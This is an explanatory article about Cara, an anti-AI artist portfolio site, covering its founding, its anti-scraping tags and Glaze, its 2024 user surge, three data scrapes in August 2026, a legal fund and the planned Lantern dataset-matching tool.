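Zhang opened Cara for public testing on 2 January 2023, eleven days before other artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit she later joined. Both were responses to changes in 2022, when image generators improved quickly and AI pictures started to appear beside artists' own work on portfolio websites.

DeviantArt launched its generator, DreamUp, that November. At first, artists had to opt out if they didn't want outside developers to train on their pictures. The company reversed this only after artists protested. In December, members of ArtStation, the main portfolio site for people who make art for games and films, covered it in "No AI" signs. ArtStation went on hosting AI pictures and offered artists a tag to put on their own work. Almost four years later, *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* (Foley, 2026)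 reported that the site had changed course.

Zhang has given a fairly narrow reason for starting Cara, saying in August 2026 that artists wanted "a place online where platforms don't feed their work to AI". A platform's owner can promise this because it depends only on the owner's conduct, but keeping everyone else from copying the pictures is much harder.

Zhang probably founded Cara in 2022 and opened it to users in January 2023, though sources differ on when it began. PCWPlus' *Egy Reddit-felhasználó azt állítja, sikeresen ellopta a Cara teljes adatbázisát*, a Hungarian news report, dates the founding to 2022, and Cara's first post supports the January opening. Some listings give a launch date of 15 December 2022, which seems to come from the registration of Cara's web address.

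Zhang built Cara with a small team of volunteers and paid for it herself, according to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*. She had already helped design other people's software, and she knew from her years as an agent what illustrators and concept artists needed from a portfolio. PetaPixel's *Cara’s Glaze Integration Provides Artists Protection Against AI Scraping* (2023) called her an alumna of CGHub, an earlier portfolio site for digital artists that closed in 2014. Early on, Cara was mainly for artists in the entertainment industry, and one of its purposes was to help them find work.

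### Rules and tools

In *A critique of Cara.app*, the French illustrator David Revoy described the site as a fusion of an Instagram timeline and an ArtStation portfolio. Everyone starts with a "community" account. Artists can also have a "portfolio" account, which works the same way but carries a badge.

Cara filters uploads with a detector from Hive, a content moderation company, which estimates whether a picture was AI-generated. The detector can miss AI pictures and flag human ones. Zhang at first withheld Hive's name to make the filter harder to abuse, then disclosed it in April 2023. Cara's team has written that the ban on AI portfolios will stay until regulation resolves the ethical and privacy problems with training datasets.

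Cara automatically adds a NoAI tag to every picture to discourage scraping. The tag is a label in a web page's code requesting that scrapers not use the content for AI training. On ArtStation in 2022, artists had to add it themselves. Cara also has a robots.txt file, a standard list of instructions for automated visitors, with an instruction not to scrape for AI. Both are only requests, and Cara's team warns in its FAQ that the tags won't stop someone determined to ignore them and that no method can guarantee the safety of a public picture.

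Zhang also kept Cara out of federated services, networks in which separately run sites share copies of posts. Artists who wanted to reach people on those networks disliked the decision. PCWPlus reported that it cost Cara a lot of revenue, but PCWPlus seems to have misread Zhang's statement. She said only that the decision had made Cara unpopular with artists.

In December 2023 the team added Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. People barely notice the changes, but they are meant to make a model that trains on the picture learn the wrong things about its style, so that it becomes worse at imitating the artist. Anyone can still download a glazed picture, so Glaze doesn't prevent scraping, although some coverage presented it as protection against it.

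Glaze needs a lot of computing power, so Cara rationed it with daily credits. By April 2024 Zhang had noticed that some people were opening several accounts to get more credits, and that some of them did nothing else on the site. On 29 May the team paused Glaze for community accounts. Hundreds of thousands of people joined over the following days. New accounts are community accounts by default, so most of these people probably couldn't use Glaze on Cara at first.

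### The rush of June 2024

New users came to Cara because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had announced that from 26 June 2024 it would train its AI on users' posts. Many artists relied on Instagram to show their work. Cara grew from 40,000 users to 650,000 in about a week, according to *Entrepreneur*. "We were not expecting this," Zhang told the *Washington Post*. She had meant to let the site grow slowly.

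Revoy wrote that almost every artist he knew was opening a profile on Cara. This worried him, and he attributed the rush partly to the fear of missing out. He suspected that "No AI" was turning into a commercial slogan and expected already famous artists to gain the most. He called the early enthusiasm the honeymoon phase of a future toxic relationship, because artists had been through the same thing with other platforms.

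Artists whom Creative Boom interviewed that June were cautiously hopeful but tired at the thought of rebuilding their audiences on a small site. Some thought Cara too "artist-centric", with few of the ordinary viewers who might buy a print or book a tattoo. This is a bigger problem for illustrators who live on private commissions than for concept artists. The illustrators need to reach people outside the field, and Instagram is hard to replace for that, whatever Meta does with their pictures. Concept artists want to be seen by art directors, many of whom are artists themselves and could well be on Cara.

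Growth then slowed. Cara had 1.5 million registered users by August 2026, about two-fifths of whom had joined in that one week in 2024. Registered users aren't necessarily active, and some who signed up that week may never have posted much.

### Who pays for Cara

The sudden rush of users left Cara, a free service, with a $96,280 bill from its hosting company, Vercel, which charges by usage. Zhang had no investors to help pay it. She has avoided venture capital because she doesn't want investors' interests to compete with those of the artists.

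Creative Boom called Cara "crowdfunded", but Creative Bloq and, two years later, Nanda reported that Zhang funded it. Both accounts are partly true, since joining is free and users can choose to donate. In August 2026, more than three and a half years after Cara opened, volunteers still ran the site, which was officially still in beta.

One of Creative Boom's doubts was that other technology organisations, including OpenAI, had also started with good intentions and later put profit first. This arrangement answers that doubt because Cara has no shareholders pressing for a return. But Cara depends heavily on one person's money and on unpaid workers, so any sudden cost is a serious problem.

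### Three scrapes in August 2026

On 13 August 2026 a Reddit user announced in DefendingAIArt, a forum for supporters of AI art, that he had scraped all of Cara, calling it a "fun project". PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026) reported his figures of more than 12 million works, just over 12 terabytes of data, and a cost of under $10. Zhang told Nanda that the scrape had cost her "a few thousand dollars" in server fees.

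His purpose wasn't clear at first. PetaPixel pointed out that a basic image model needs billions of captioned pictures, so 12 million would be too few to train one, and guessed that he had picked Cara because it opposed AI. But a much smaller collection can be enough to adapt an existing model to a certain kind of picture, so the size alone doesn't make the scrape harmless. The scraper, who goes by "Heft", later said he had considered the pictures open source and free to use for developing new models. By another account, he never intended to give the data to anyone else.

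The second scrape took place on 15 August and took mostly links. The Taiwanese report *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* (林, 2026) used Cara's own timeline and put the total at about nine million image addresses. Others have counted 8.5 million, and the difference may only be rounding. According to Nanda, this scraper was a copycat who used generative AI and had never scraped a site before. Zhang took that as a sign that scraping was getting easier and harder to guard against.

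A list of links contains less than a set of pictures, but anyone with the list can download the pictures from Cara for as long as they stay online, as with the LAION datasets in *Andersen*.

Zhang disclosed the third scrape on 22 August. It was by far the smallest, at about 123,000 images, but it also included users' names, locations, comments and written posts. The scraper put the material on a torrent site, where people who download a file can share pieces of it with one another. This makes it hard to remove, because there may be no single company that holds the only copy. It was arguably the worst of the three for the people affected, since artists may want strangers to see their pictures but not to collect their locations too.

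### Apology, removal requests and the argument over consent

Heft apologised and deleted his dataset after artists told him how they felt about it. "He didn't realise how hurt people would get," Zhang told Nanda. If he hadn't shared the dataset with anyone, deleting it was about the best possible remedy for the first scrape, but outsiders have only his word that he hadn't.

The second dataset was on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Sources disagree about what the company did. Nanda reported on 25 August that the data was still up despite many requests to remove it. According to Cara's timeline, as 林 relayed it, the team contacted the scraper and Hugging Face without success. Hugging Face said the dataset held no copies of Cara's pictures, only links to public pages elsewhere. According to another account, the company deleted the metadata (information about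 the pictures) but left the links.

These versions can be reconciled. In all of them, the links stayed up. The company may have removed only the metadata, and Cara's team, which wanted the links gone, would reasonably have called that a failure.

Even on DefendingAIArt, users disagreed about the first scrape. AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026) reported that some users called Heft a hero, while others were annoyed that people assumed they approved. "We can be pro-AI and still ethical," one wrote. Several blamed Cara for being easy to scrape. One argued that its promise of protection was meaningless and gave artists false security, because "if you can see an image on the internet, bots can see it too".

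The technical point is correct, and Cara's team had said much the same in its FAQ. The complaint about false security is harder to dismiss, because Zhang called Cara a "safe space", news outlets repeated the phrase, and an artist who joined in a hurry in 2024 might well not have read the FAQ. But most people had joined because Cara promised not to hand their work to AI developers the way Meta planned to, and the August scrapes didn't break that promise.

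Zhang was more concerned with the moral argument that people who post in public have accepted whatever happens next. "A door not being bank vault-strong isn't an invitation to violate," she wrote. In response to Heft's appeal to open source, she also pointed out that people who share code openly attach licences to it and expect others to respect them. Cara's users had given no licence for AI training.

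Cara could make scraping harder by hiding pictures from anyone who isn't logged in, but PCWPlus' *A Cara felvenné a harcot az adatlopással szemben* reported that Zhang refused to do this. She wrote that artists should be able to show their work to the world without other people violating their rights, and that she wouldn't close Cara to outsiders just because some people thought consent didn't always count. Many artists also post online to attract commissions, and a login wall would shrink Cara's already small audience of non-artists. Since anyone can register, it would probably only slow scrapers down.

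It might have helped legally, though. In July 2026, Singapore's data protection regulator issued guidance that lets organisations developing generative AI scrape publicly available personal data without consent. If the data is behind a barrier such as registration, they must first assess carefully whether it still counts as public. The guidance concerns personal data rather than copyright, so it applies more to the names and locations in the third scrape than to the pictures. It is unclear whether the guidance would cover an individual acting alone.

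### The legal fund and the appeal to lawmakers

On 23 August, the day after she disclosed the third scrape, Zhang launched *Help Cara Fight Scrapers with Legal Fund* on the fundraising site GoFundMe. She raised $66,000 in a day and had $70,000 by 25 August. PCWPlus reported that most of the money would pay for legal advice about Cara's options.

Cara needs that advice because its position differs from Zhang's in her own lawsuits, where she sues over photographs she made. The artists who post on Cara presumably own the copyright in most of its pictures, so the platform would have to support them in bringing claims or find another basis for its own, possibly its terms of use, which forbid unauthorised scraping. The scrapers also appear to be individuals. Suing them might discourage others, but they could probably not pay much in damages, and a lawsuit can easily cost more than $70,000.

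Zhang had been asking for political help since the first scrape. "The laws don't help us, the governments don't help us," she wrote on Instagram on 14 August, and she asked where the officials and lawmakers were who could help. She objected that people expected her, the founder of a volunteer-run site, to have sophisticated defences against attacks. Her appeal seems to have been addressed to governments everywhere. In the United States, where she lives, scraping public data to train AI is not clearly illegal, as Nanda noted, so there was a gap for lawmakers to fill.

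### Lantern

Heft went from scraping Cara to working with its founder within about two weeks. He first made a tool that let Cara's users check whether the second scrape had included their pictures. He and Zhang then began work on a larger tool, Lantern, which is meant to tell artists when their work appears in a public AI dataset. Some accounts also describe him as a troubleshooter for Cara, but Nanda and 林 mention only his work on the tools, so it is unclear whether he has a wider role at the site.

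Lantern is designed to turn an artist's picture into a short code, called a fingerprint. The code can't be turned back into the picture, and Lantern doesn't need to store the original. The system regularly checks newly published image datasets for matching codes and sends the artist a link to any dataset where it finds one. Cara's team describes Lantern as open source, so others will be able to inspect how it works.

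At the start of September 2026, Lantern was still in development. 林 found no published release date, no list of the datasets it would search, and no figure for how often it would detect a match. The detection rate will matter a great deal, because pictures in datasets are often resized or cropped, and a fingerprint that is too strict would miss them. The team hasn't announced any help with removal, so artists would have to pursue that themselves.

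A match would show that a picture is in a dataset, but not that anyone trained a model on it. Lantern also can't search collections that companies keep private, such as the training data that the artists in *Andersen* could get only through the court. It would probably have missed the first August scrape, if Heft did keep the 12 million pictures to himself.
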